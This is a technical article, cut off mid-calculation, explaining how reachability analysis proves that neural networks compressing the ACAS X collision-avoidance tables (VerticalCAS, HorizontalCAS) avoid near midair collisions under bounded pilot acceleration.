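# Safety guarantees for neural-network aircraft collision avoidance: reachability analysis under bounded dynamics, pilot delay and sensor error

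## Collision avoidance advisories and the neural networks proposed to give them

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and, when a collision looks imminent, advises the pilot how to manoeuvre. The newest family of these systems, ACAS X, chooses its advisories using a very large table of scores that engineers compute in advance. The table takes up so much memory on aircraft computers that researchers have proposed small neural networks to imitate it. A network gives an output even for the many inputs that nobody has tested, and a wrong output could send one aircraft towards another. One way to address this risk is reachability analysis, which computes every situation that an encounter between two aircraft could develop into, within stated limits on how they move, and checks whether any is a near collision. The central work, Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing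 Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), applies the method to two open-source research systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS.

### The last minute

Onboard collision avoidance is the third layer of protection in the air, after airspace design and flight planning (eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes, westbound at even ones) and air traffic control. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that the onboard system works independently of the other two layers and is most active in the final minute before an impending collision. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is called the intruder.

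A crew can get two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory alerts the crew to the intruder, and pilots are instructed not to manoeuvre on it alone. A resolution advisory, or advisory for short, is a command to manoeuvre, such as "climb at least 1,500 ft/min", and pilots train to obey it immediately, as Wagner set out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

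Collision avoidance systems aim to prevent near midair collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. The definition is based on the typical size of crewed aircraft, and it lets analysts treat both aircraft as points. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision.

The system in service is TCAS II, which certain commercial aircraft in the United States have had to carry since 1993. Its rule-based logic extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each beginning after a five-second pilot delay, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves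 a required separation. In a worked example by Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 ft and the chosen direction is down. "Do not climb" does not achieve that separation but "descend at 1,500 ft/min" does, so the logic issues the latter rather than the stronger "descend at 2,500 ft/min".

TCAS has a good record. According to simulation estimates in the same review, it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews comply. But TCAS relies on a single projection of the future, which is wrong when people behave differently than it assumes. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. Denser traffic has also brought more nuisance alerts, and engineers have found the rules hard to revise because changing one can affect the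 collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

### How the table is made

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support the development of ACAS X in the early 2010s. ACAS X replaces the rules with a numeric table. For each encounter situation, the table holds one score per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the best score. Engineers specify what they want to avoid and how aircraft are likely to move, and an optimisation computes the scores.

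The mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which represents repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It has four parts. VerticalCAS is a small, public example that Julian and Kochenderfer modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa, the variant for large crewed aircraft.

A *state* describes the encounter at one moment. VerticalCAS uses five variables: the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and τ (tau), the number of seconds until horizontal separation is lost. Because the system gives only climb and descent advisories and has no control over the horizontal geometry, it represents that geometry with τ alone.

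The *actions* are nine advisories, and the system gives one each second. Clear of conflict (COC) lets the ownship maneuver freely within an assumed limit. Four others are do not climb, do not descend, climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, and descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The remaining four are stronger versions that require a sharper response, and two of them have a target of 2,500 ft/min.

*Transition probabilities* give the likelihood of each possible next state. In VerticalCAS, each aircraft takes the average of its permitted accelerations with probability 0.5 and each extreme with probability 0.25, which makes nine combinations for the pair.

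The *reward* is mostly a set of penalties, with a large one for an NMAC and small ones for alerts, reversals of direction, changes of strength, and advisories that take the ownship through the intruder's altitude. Without the smaller penalties, the best policy would be to alert all the time.

The score Q(s, a) of advisory *a* in state *s* is the total reward to expect from giving it and choosing well from then on. All scores start at zero, and the computer revises them repeatedly by the Bellman equation:

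Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and γ is a discount factor that makes the calculation converge. The sum runs over all next states, and the maximum over all advisories *a*′ available there, so each state's score assumes the best available advisory is chosen a second later. Since τ counts down, the computation can start when separation is lost and work backwards. The final policy is to issue the advisory with the highest Q in each state.

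Some of the resulting behaviour was never explicitly programmed. In an example policy from Katz and colleagues, with both aircraft level and at nearly the same altitude, the best choice is to wait a few seconds before issuing an advisory, until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. Very late in an encounter, the best choice is to issue no advisory when neither a climb nor a descent can still prevent the collision.

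Because the exact state is uncertain in flight, the ACAS X tracker supplies a set of weighted possible states, and the system averages the scores using those weights. It can then add online costs, which are adjustments made during operation, for example to suppress descend advisories near the ground.

### ACAS X in 2026

The American and European standards bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, finalised the first version of the ACAS Xa standards in September 2018, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* brought ACAS Xa into the international rules through provisions that became applicable on 3 November 2022. European Union law has let airliners carry ACAS Xa in place of the current system since 10 March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported.

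ACAS Xa equipment has not yet entered service. The FAA stopped accepting new applications for TCAS II in March 2022, yet by September 2023 nobody had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit, as Maggard reported in *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), a set of FAA slides. In June 2026, AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) described ACAS Xa as approved in Europe but not yet deployed. The manufacturer ACSS told AIN to expect it between 2035 and 2040, since the FAA requires it only on entirely new aircraft types. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB recommended ACAS X for new aircraft and as a retrofit. Congress could bring deployment forward, and two bills on collision avoidance were still in negotiation when the article was published. The International Federation of Airworthiness claims that ACAS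 Xa is already replacing TCAS II in the field, but AIN's account is more believable because it comes from a company that makes the equipment and would have good reason to advertise a system in service.

ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft, adds turn advisories. It too has a published standard, and NASA's Ikhana drone has flown demonstrations with it. AIN reports that ACSS plans to certify its version in 2027.

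Both variants, as standardised, perform lookups in the table that manufacturers receive with the standard. Katz and colleagues mention neural networks only as recent research into compressing the table. There is so far no sign that any fielded version uses a neural network, and the first ACAS Xa units to enter service most likely won't use one either.

### Training a network to imitate the table

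Every variable added to the state multiplies the size of the table. VerticalCAS divides relative altitude into 65 values, each vertical rate into 39 and τ into 41, and there are nine possible previous advisories. That makes about 36 million states with nine scores each, which take up 1.22 GB at four bytes per score. The real tables are far larger. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the ACAS X optimisation at hundreds of gigabytes and a heavily thinned-out horizontal table for ACAS Xu at more than 2 GB. Current avionics have hundreds of megabytes of memory.

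*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed saving storage by training a neural network to reproduce the ACAS Xu table and carrying the network instead. In simulated encounters, the network performed as well as the table. Splitting the table into parts and training a small network for each kept the running time comparable to that of a table lookup. Julian and Kochenderfer report a 1,000-fold reduction in storage.

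Each layer of the networks multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative values with zero. The last layer leaves negative values unchanged and outputs one score per advisory. Training a network to output only the best advisory would be simpler, but ACAS X needs all the scores to choose sensibly when there are several intruders.

Training adjusts the weights to make a measure of error, the loss, as small as possible. The usual loss is the squared difference between the network's score and the table's, and it suits this task badly. Suppose "climb" scores slightly better than "descend" in the table. If the network puts "climb" a little too high, nothing changes. If it puts "climb" the same amount too low, the order may flip, and the pilot gets the opposite instruction. The squared error is identical in the two cases. The 2019 networks therefore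 use a lopsided loss, where *e* is the size of the error, N the number of advisories and *c* a constant set to 40:

| | Network's score too low | Network's score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Table's best advisory | c(N − 1)(e² + e) | e² |
| Any other advisory | e² | c(e² + e) |

With nine advisories and an error of 0.1, the penalty is 35.2 for scoring the best advisory too low, 0.01 for scoring it too high, and 4.4 for scoring one of the others too high. Without the factor N − 1, the right advisory would tend to have too little influence on training, because each state has eight wrong ones. The loss includes an unsquared *e* because a squared term would be almost zero for small errors.

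### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

HorizontalCAS, based on early versions of ACAS Xu, is the counterpart for turns. Its state consists of the range and bearing of the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the two speeds (fixed at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder), the previous advisory, and τ, here the time until loss of vertical separation. It has five advisories: COC, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

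| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| States in the table | 36.4 million | 21.8 million |
| Networks | 9, one per previous advisory | 40, one per pairing of previous advisory and τ value |
| Inputs to each network | relative altitude, ownship vertical rate, τ | range, bearing, relative heading |
| Table storage | 1.22 GB | 40.6 MB |
| Network storage | 103 KB | 442 KB |
| Same advisory as the table | 94.9% | 97.9% |

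Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units, so a VerticalCAS network has fewer than 3,000 parameters. HorizontalCAS has networks for only eight values of τ from 0 to 60 seconds and rounds τ down to the nearest of these, so it treats an intruder 59 seconds from losing vertical separation as if only 40 seconds remained.

The published storage figures overstate the reduction for VerticalCAS. Its table covers 39 vertical rates for the intruder, but its networks cover only one, because Julian and Kochenderfer restricted their analysis to intruders in level flight and dropped that input. A table with the same restriction would take about 32 MB, which makes the reduction roughly 320-fold instead of the 12,000-fold the published figures suggest. For HorizontalCAS, the reduction is a little over 90-fold. The 97.9% figure is for networks that take range and bearing, so it may not hold for the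 networks used in the safety analysis, which take the intruder's position in Cartesian coordinates.

The published proofs are about these systems. Julian and Kochenderfer call them notional examples, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full state spaces of ACAS Xa and Xu are larger by up to four orders of magnitude. A proof about VerticalCAS is evidence that the method can work, but it does not certify any system that an airline could install.

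Even for the small systems, the network and table disagree in 5.1% and 2.1% of cases. If the percentages refer to the grid points that the networks cover, which seems likely, that is about 48,000 states for VerticalCAS and 45,000 for HorizontalCAS. Many of these disagreements must be harmless, such as an alert that comes a second early while the intruder is still far off. Others could be a "descend" where the table has "climb" and five seconds remain, and the percentage counts both kinds equally. It also counts single moments, whereas an encounter is a chain of advisories one second apart, each of which affects where the ownship is when the next one is given. A later advisory may correct an early mistake or make it worse, so the percentage doesn't show whether any such chain, from any starting position, can end in an NMAC.

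## The reachable set: how all outcomes of an encounter are bounded

### Checking the network on its own

Researchers can check a collision avoidance network in two ways. An open-loop check considers a single evaluation of the network and tests whether the output meets some condition for every input in a given region. A closed-loop check follows the network and the aircraft together over time. Most published work on these networks is open loop, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), even though avoiding collisions is a closed-loop problem.

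In the best-known open-loop check, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues listed ten properties that prototype ACAS Xu networks should have and tested them with a tool they introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). Each property pairs a region of encounters with a condition on the scores. Property 3, for example, requires the network to advise a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Another requires a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left.

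Testing sample encounters can't prove such a property, because each region contains infinitely many inputs. Reluplex works on the network's equations instead. Each unit in a hidden layer either passes its value on or replaces it with zero. Once this choice is fixed for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, and standard methods can find an input that breaks the property or show that there isn't one. But each prototype network has 300 units, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that Reluplex sets these choices aside at first and tries to solve only the linear part. This avoids most of the combinations and made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

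The ten properties are still a standard test. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools that began in 2020, includes them as a benchmark. Its tasks are open loop, as one team's tool description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, shows. The organisers test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 prototype networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 cases. In the original experiments, a case took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the latest competition, three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

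The networks satisfied the required property in 139 cases and violated it in 47. At least 41 of the violations concern properties 1 to 4, since the other six properties account for only six cases. A tool gets credit for finding a violation only if it supplies an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on that input to confirm it. So the prototype networks don't always do what their designers expected, though a violation doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

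Even a network with all ten properties would not necessarily be safe. Suppose the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and an intruder at 185 ft/s, head-on at the same altitude and 10,000 ft apart, so that they meet in 26 seconds. The network advises a strong left turn. A second later the ownship points 3° further left, the intruder is slightly to the right of its nose, and the network advises a strong right turn, which undoes the first. If the network keeps alternating, it advises a turn every second, as property 3 requires. But the ownship's heading only varies between 0° and 3°, so it has moved less than 150 ft sideways by the time the aircraft meet, and the encounter ends in an NMAC.

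A condition on single evaluations cannot exclude this failure, because the failure arises from a sequence of evaluations. Julian and Kochenderfer call such conditions "sanity checks", and later work supports that description. Bak and Tran found encounters in which the prototype networks allow or even cause collisions, although the sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight.

### Following every encounter at once

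Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, use a verifier for one narrow job, which is to find out what the network can advise within a small region of states. They leave the motion of the aircraft to a separate calculation. The method goes as follows:

1. Divide the possible encounter states into small boxes, called cells.
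2. For each cell, find every advisory that the network could give at any point inside it.
3. Collect the cells in which an encounter can begin. They form the first reachable set.
4. For each cell in the set, and each advisory found for it, compute the region of states that the aircraft could be in one second later. Put every cell that this region touches into the next reachable set.
5. Add the cells at the edge of the grid, where a new intruder could appear.
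6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until an NMAC cell enters the set or the set stops changing.

(In the collision avoidance paper, the pseudocode for step 4 adds the old cell to the new set. This must be a misprint, since the text and the general version of the algorithm both add the cells that the region touches.)

For VerticalCAS, the first reachable set contains every cell with τ = 40 seconds, whatever the altitude and vertical rate. Each step lowers τ by one second and adds the cells with the highest and lowest relative altitudes, because an intruder could arrive from above or below with less than 40 seconds to go. The calculation continues with τ held at zero once it gets there, since the intruder might be flying alongside the ownship at the same speed. HorizontalCAS starts at τ = 80 seconds and adds new intruders at the edge of the sensing range.

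In step 2, the verifier takes a cell and one advisory and searches for a point in the cell where that advisory has the best score. If it finds one, it adds the advisory to the cell's list, and if it proves that none exists, it leaves the advisory off. A cell well inside the "climb" region has only "climb" on its list, while a cell on the border between "climb" and "descend" has both. Step 4 then allows the network to give either advisory from anywhere in the border cell.

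The main collision avoidance results use the verifier ReluVal, which takes a range for each input and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the scores. Ordinary range arithmetic would make these ranges far too wide because it treats related quantities as unrelated. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, for example, it puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. ReluVal carries formulas in terms of the inputs through the network so that such terms can cancel. If the final ranges still don't settle the question, it splits the cell and repeats the analysis on each piece.

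Julian and Kochenderfer compared ReluVal with two alternatives on a simpler control problem, which had 341,523 cells and three possible actions:

| Method | Actions found, all cells together | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random points per cell | 344,126 | 173 seconds |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 seconds |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 15.9 hours |

Random sampling missed only one action, but a proof has to account for every action because a missing one could lead to a collision. Reluplex reported three actions that occur just outside the edges of their cells, and these disappeared with a stricter tolerance. The totals imply that fewer than 1% of the cells had more than one action on their list, so assuming that any listed action can occur anywhere in its cell loosens the bound only slightly.

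### One step in numbers

Take a VerticalCAS cell of about average size, in which the intruder is 200 to 216 ft above the ownship and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. The intruder flies level. Suppose the cell's list includes "descend at 1,500 ft/min or more".

The analysis assumes that a pilot who gets this advisory accelerates downwards at 12.2 ft/s², give or take an amount δ (delta). In the simplest case, δ is zero and the acceleration is exactly −12.2. If *h* is the intruder's relative altitude, *v* the ownship's vertical rate and *a* its acceleration, the values one second later are:

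h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

The extreme values come from the edges of the cell:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude h′ | 200 − 2 + 6.1 = 204.1 ft | 216 − 0 + 6.1 = 222.1 ft |
| Vertical rate v′ | 0 − 12.2 = −12.2 ft/s | 2 − 12.2 = −10.2 ft/s |

The resulting box is larger than it needs to be. The lowest h′ occurs only if the ownship was climbing at 2 ft/s, and the lowest v′ only if it was flying level, so the corner that combines them is impossible. Julian and Kochenderfer trim the box with a third quantity, in which the acceleration cancels out:

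2h′ + v′ = 2(h − v − a/2) + (v + a) = 2h − v

In the example, 2h − v lies between 398 and 432. The box alone would allow 2h′ + v′ to range from 396 to 434, so the new limits cut off two opposite corners and remove half of the excess area.

The constraint is more useful when δ is greater than zero. With δ = 1, the acceleration may lie anywhere between −13.2 and −11.2 ft/s². The box then allows values of 2h′ + v′ from 394 to 436, but the constraint's limits are still 398 and 432 because *a* does not appear in them. The constraint also excludes an ownship that has gained the most downward speed while covering the least distance, which would require two different accelerations in the same second.

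The last part of the step is to find the cells the region touches. If the neighbouring cells are the same size as the first one and their edges line up, the region touches four. The next repetition treats all four as wholly reachable, although the states that can occur would fill only one cell. In these four cells, τ is one second lower, and the next advisories come from the network used when the previous advisory was "descend".

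This blurring alone would soon make the reachable set fill the grid. It doesn't because the network keeps advising a descent, and the ownship picks up speed away from the intruder faster than the blur spreads. To check the calculation, Julian and Kochenderfer moved 500 random points from one cell forward by one second, and all of them landed inside the computed region.

Turns are harder to bound because the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading all change together. Bounds in terms of range and bearing were too loose, so the HorizontalCAS networks in the safety analysis take the intruder's position as a distance ahead (*x*) and a distance to the side (*y*). Julian and Kochenderfer compute the next position as if both aircraft flew straight, then add correction terms for the turns. These corrections are small. In one second, an ownship flying at 200 ft/s and turning at 3.5° per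 second ends up about 6 ft to the side and about 0.1 ft short of where straight flight would have taken it.

They bound each term separately and add up the bounds. They then rotate the result by the angle of the ownship's turn, since *x* and *y* are relative to its nose, and draw a new box around the rotated result. Each of these operations adds states that can't occur, and HorizontalCAS has no constraint like the one in VerticalCAS to remove some of them.

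### Why a set that stops changing is a proof

The safety argument is an induction. The first reachable set contains every state in which an encounter can begin. If one set contains every state an encounter could be in at a given moment, the next contains every state it could be in a second later. So no encounter can leave the sets. Once two consecutive sets are identical, all later ones are the same, so a finite calculation covers encounters of any length. If none of the sets contains an NMAC cell, no encounter can end in an NMAC.

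With δ = 0, the VerticalCAS set stopped changing 29 seconds after τ reached zero, and the HorizontalCAS set after 115 seconds. Neither contained an NMAC cell. The sets aren't guaranteed to stop changing, but they must eventually repeat, possibly after a very long time, because the grid has finitely many cells and each set determines the next once τ is zero. A repeating cycle without NMAC cells would give the same guarantee as a set that stops changing.

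The argument is valid, so its force depends on its premises.

The VerticalCAS grid covers relative altitudes up to 3,000 ft and ownship vertical rates up to 2,500 ft/min, while the original table extends to 8,000 ft and 6,000 ft/min. The smaller altitude range doesn't weaken the proof, because an intruder from further away enters through the cells at the edge of the grid. Julian and Kochenderfer don't describe a similar entry rule for vertical rate. An ownship that is free to accelerate under COC could exceed 2,500 ft/min, so the proof is best read as applying only to ownships that stay within that limit.

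**The verifier must find every advisory the network could give.** Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so a network's output can change slightly with the order in which a program does the additions. When two advisories have almost equal scores, a verifier could rule out one that the network on the aircraft occasionally gives. Bak and Tran note that this can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. They avoid the problem by rounding the inputs to a finite number of values and running the network on each, but their guarantee then applies only to a system that rounds its inputs the same way.

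Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one such answer and more than 3,000 correct ones. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. These counts don't transfer directly to the aircraft proofs, because ReluVal was not in the competition and a mistake endangers a reachability proof only if it rules out an advisory that the network can give. Mistakenly keeping an advisory that the network can't give only enlarges the reachable set. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce a proof whenever they claim that no counterexample exists, which would reduce the need to trust the tool.

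Strictly speaking, all the VerticalCAS proofs have a gap, because they don't cover every permitted motion. The bounds on h′ and v′ hold for any acceleration within the limits, but the constraint on 2h′ + v′ assumes that the acceleration stays constant during each second. A pilot who pulls harder in the second half of a second than in the first can violate it. The size of the error depends on how much the acceleration may vary. Under COC, the acceleration may lie anywhere within 3 + δ ft/s² of zero, so after one step the relative altitude could be about 0.75 ft outside the computed region with δ = 0, and about 2 ft outside it with δ = 5. Under the other advisories, the acceleration stays within δ of a fixed value, so the error is zero with δ = 0 and a little over a foot with δ = 5. These errors are small compared with a typical cell.

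Of the analysis's assumptions, real traffic seems most likely to break the one that new intruders enter only at the edge of the grid. The VerticalCAS analysis lets τ fall by exactly one second every second, but τ depends on the speeds and headings of both aircraft. An intruder passing at a safe distance could turn towards the ownship and bring τ down to ten seconds almost at once. If it is at nearly the same altitude, the encounter begins in the middle of the grid, where the analysis adds no new intruders. HorizontalCAS has the corresponding gap when a nearby intruder well above the ownship suddenly descends. Adding more starting cells would close both gaps, but some of those encounters leave too little time for any advisory to work, which would make a proof impossible.

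**The assumption is that any NMAC shows up at one of the one-second steps.** Two aircraft could enter and leave the NMAC region between checks. This hardly matters for VerticalCAS, where an ownship with constant acceleration during the second could dip less than 2 ft into the region before leaving it. HorizontalCAS aircraft can close at up to 385 ft/s, so a path that cuts the edge of the 500 ft circle could reach about 39 ft inside it undetected. In the proofs with δ = 0, the aircraft stay apart by much more than is needed to rule this out, so missed entries matter only for a proof that succeeds by a narrow margin. Bak and Tran also check for collisions once a second, and they point out that enlarging the sets slightly would extend the analysis to the time between checks.

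The reachable set is computed for an encounter with one intruder. With two, the system has to combine the scores for both, and it may choose an advisory that the network would not give for either intruder alone. The set for a single intruder therefore does not bound the outcomes of an encounter with two. This is a significant restriction, because dense traffic is one of the reasons for replacing TCAS.

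### The cost, and the price of the extra states

Almost all the computing time goes into step 2. For VerticalCAS, 653,600 cells with nine previous advisories and nine candidate advisories make about 52.9 million queries to the verifier. The published figure is 52.5 million, and they took 5.54 CPU-hours. HorizontalCAS needed 14.8 billion queries, because it has more than a hundred times as many cells, with 360 segments for relative heading alone. An earlier version of the VerticalCAS analysis used Reluplex:

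| | VerticalCAS with Reluplex | VerticalCAS with ReluVal | HorizontalCAS with ReluVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells per network | about 0.41 million | 0.65 million | 74.1 million |
| Queries | 32.8 million | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| CPU-hours | 175 | 5.54 | 227 |
| Average time per query | 19 milliseconds | 0.38 milliseconds | 0.06 milliseconds |

The change of verifier cut the time per query by a factor of about 50, even though the later networks were slightly larger. The queries are independent, so they can run in parallel on many processors. They also don't depend on how the aircraft move, so once the lists of advisories exist, researchers can widen the limits on acceleration or turn rate and repeat only steps 3 to 6.

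This many cells are needed because the method includes extra states that no encounter could reach. It allows every listed advisory throughout a cell, draws regions larger than the set of states that are really reachable, and rounds those regions up to whole cells. The result is an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. A safety proof is still valid, because the extra states can cause a false alarm but can't cause the method to miss a real NMAC. If the proof fails, the NMAC cell that stopped the calculation may contain a real collision or only unreachable states.

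Slow movement can make the analysis overestimate the reachable set. Suppose a cell is 16 ft high and the ownship climbs through it at a steady 1 to 2 ft/s. The ownship leaves the cell within 16 seconds, but after one second it could still be inside, so the cell is in its own next reachable set. The analysis then treats the whole cell as reachable again, and this repeats at every step, as if the ownship could stay there forever. The remedy is to use smaller cells, at least where they matter. The VerticalCAS grid is finest where the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, and the HorizontalCAS grid is finest around the NMAC region and the areas that lead to it.

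Julian and Kochenderfer measured the effect of the extra states on the mountain car, the classic control problem on which they also compared the verifiers. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. At each step, a network chooses between driving left, driving right and using no power. The proof has to show that the car always gets to the top, so the reachable set begins as the entire grid and has to shrink until only the goal is left. To make it shrink that far, Julian and Kochenderfer split every cell that appeared in its own next reachable set. The finest cells were where the car moves slowly, such as near the bottom of the valley and on the stretch of hill where full power only just overcomes gravity.

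They then added a disturbance to the engine's output, up to a maximum *w*, where 1 is the engine's full power. Using the reachability method, they proved that the car always reaches the top for *w* up to 0.25. They also ran 10,000 simulations from random starting states with the disturbance always working against the engine, and the car reached the top at every level below 0.5. With random disturbances the level made no difference, since pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, so random simulation would not have revealed a problem at any level.

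So the car may tolerate up to twice the disturbance that the method can prove it tolerates. The simulations don't prove this, because they covered a limited number of starting states and one pattern of disturbance, and the car might still fail somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5. Smaller cells could narrow the gap, but halving their width in each dimension would multiply their number by four for the mountain car, which has two state variables, and by eight for HorizontalCAS, which would then have almost 600 million.

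## Bounded acceleration: how sluggishly or sharply the aircraft may respond

In VerticalCAS, δ is the amount by which the ownship's acceleration may differ from the expected value, and it plays the same role as the mountain car's disturbance. Julian and Kochenderfer raised δ from 0 to 6 ft/s² in steps of 1 and recomputed the reachable set each time. The proof succeeded up to δ = 5 and failed at δ = 6. Whether a tolerance of 5 ft/s² is enough depends on how pilots actually accelerate. It also depends on whether pilots hold the advised vertical rate after reaching it and whether the intruder flies level, because the proof assumes both whatever the value of δ.

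### Why a proof needs firm limits

In the optimisation behind the VerticalCAS table, an ownship under COC may accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction, and each extreme has a probability of 0.25 every second. A level ownship therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of accelerating downwards at the limit for five seconds in a row, after which it would be descending at 3,210 ft/min. The optimisation balances the risk from such a sequence against a penalty for alerting. If the sequence is rare enough, the best policy leaves a small risk of an NMAC to spare the crew many needless alerts.

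A reachability analysis has no such weights. It checks only whether an NMAC is possible, so it treats a chance of 1 in 1,024 the same as one in a billion. A policy that allows a small NMAC risk under a set of limits must fail a reachability test under those limits, even if the network copies the table perfectly.

Without any limits, no policy could pass. If accelerations followed a bell curve, for example, every acceleration would have some probability above zero, including a dive in response to "climb". For this reason Julian and Kochenderfer require firm bounds, which give large disturbances a probability of exactly zero. (The alternative is to keep the probabilities and compute how likely an NMAC is, as *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does.)

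The proof accordingly uses narrower limits than the table. All values are in ft/s², and positive values point upwards:

| Advisory | Limits used to build the table | Limits used in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| COC | −10.7 to 10.7 | −(3 + δ) to 3 + δ |
| Do not climb | −16.1 to −8.33 | −12.2 ± δ |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −16.2 to −8.33 | −12.2 ± δ |
| Do not descend | 8.33 to 16.1 | 12.2 ± δ |
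| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | 8.33 to 16.2 | 12.2 ± δ |
| Strengthened descents | −16.2 to −10.7 | −13.4 ± δ |
| Strengthened climbs | 10.7 to 16.2 | 13.4 ± δ |

With δ = 0, a pilot who gets an advisory other than COC accelerates at about the average of the original range. With δ = 4, the proof covers the whole original range for all of these advisories. But the COC limits start at ±3, so covering the original range of ±10.7 would require δ = 7.7. Even the least restrictive successful proof, which limits COC to ±8, assumes that pilots fly more gently between alerts than the table allows.

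### The results for each δ

| δ (ft/s²) | Acceleration in an ordinary climb | Acceleration under COC | Minimum separation at τ = 0 | Minimum separation once the set stops changing | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | ±3 | 390 ft | 530 ft | succeeds |
| 1 | 11.2 to 13.2 | ±4 | 375 ft | 530 ft | succeeds |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | ±5 | 215 ft | 510 ft | succeeds |
| 3 | 9.2 to 15.2 | ±6 | 200 ft | 510 ft | succeeds |
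| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | ±7 | 113 ft | 420 ft | succeeds |
| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | ±8 | 101 ft | 420 ft | succeeds |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | ±9 | 12 ft | none | fails |

The separations are vertical, and an NMAC requires less than 100 ft, so the proof at δ = 5 succeeds by 1 ft. That margin is smaller than the gap in the VerticalCAS calculation, which can leave the true altitude about 2 ft outside the computed region after one step. The result at δ = 4 is more dependable because its margin is 13 ft. Errors from several steps could in principle add up to more than 13 ft, though rounding up to whole cells probably absorbs most of them.

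Separation at τ = 0 falls by 160 ft when δ rises from 1 to 2, but by only 15 ft when δ rises from 2 to 3. Julian and Kochenderfer don't explain the difference. The average cell is about 16 ft high, so rounding to whole cells is unlikely to account for the 160 ft drop by itself. It seems more likely that δ = 2 lets the ownship reach some region, unreachable at δ = 1, where the network's advisories are less helpful.

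The separation has to last beyond τ = 0 because that is when the aircraft first come within 500 ft of each other horizontally. How long they stay that close depends on their relative speed. Two aircraft that meet head-on at a combined 800 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone in 1.25 seconds. If one overtakes the other at 10 ft/s, the crossing takes 100 seconds, and if they fly side by side at the same speed, they stay within 500 ft indefinitely.

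The network must then keep the ownship away from the intruder's altitude indefinitely. Once the ownship is well clear, the network can return to COC, which leaves the pilot free to drift back towards the intruder until the network alerts again. With δ = 0, the reachable set stops changing 29 seconds after τ reaches zero, and every reachable state from then on has at least 530 ft of separation. This is more than the 390 ft at τ = 0, presumably because the aircraft in the closest encounters have had another half-minute to move apart. The fall from 530 to 420 ft as δ grows is plausible, since a pilot under COC can head back towards the intruder faster and is slower to turn away at the next advisory.

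### A climb from level flight

A simplified calculation shows how much a sluggish climb costs. Suppose the ownship is level, gets "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", accelerates at a constant *a* ft/s² and stops accelerating at 1,500 ft/min, which is 25 ft/s. Reaching that rate takes 25/a seconds and gains 312.5/a ft. The ownship covers the rest of the first 100 ft at 25 ft/s, so the total time in seconds is:

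t = 25/a + (100 − 312.5/a)/25 = 4 + 12.5/a

| Acceleration | Slowest permitted at | Time to gain 100 ft |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2 ft/s² | δ = 0 | 5.0 seconds |
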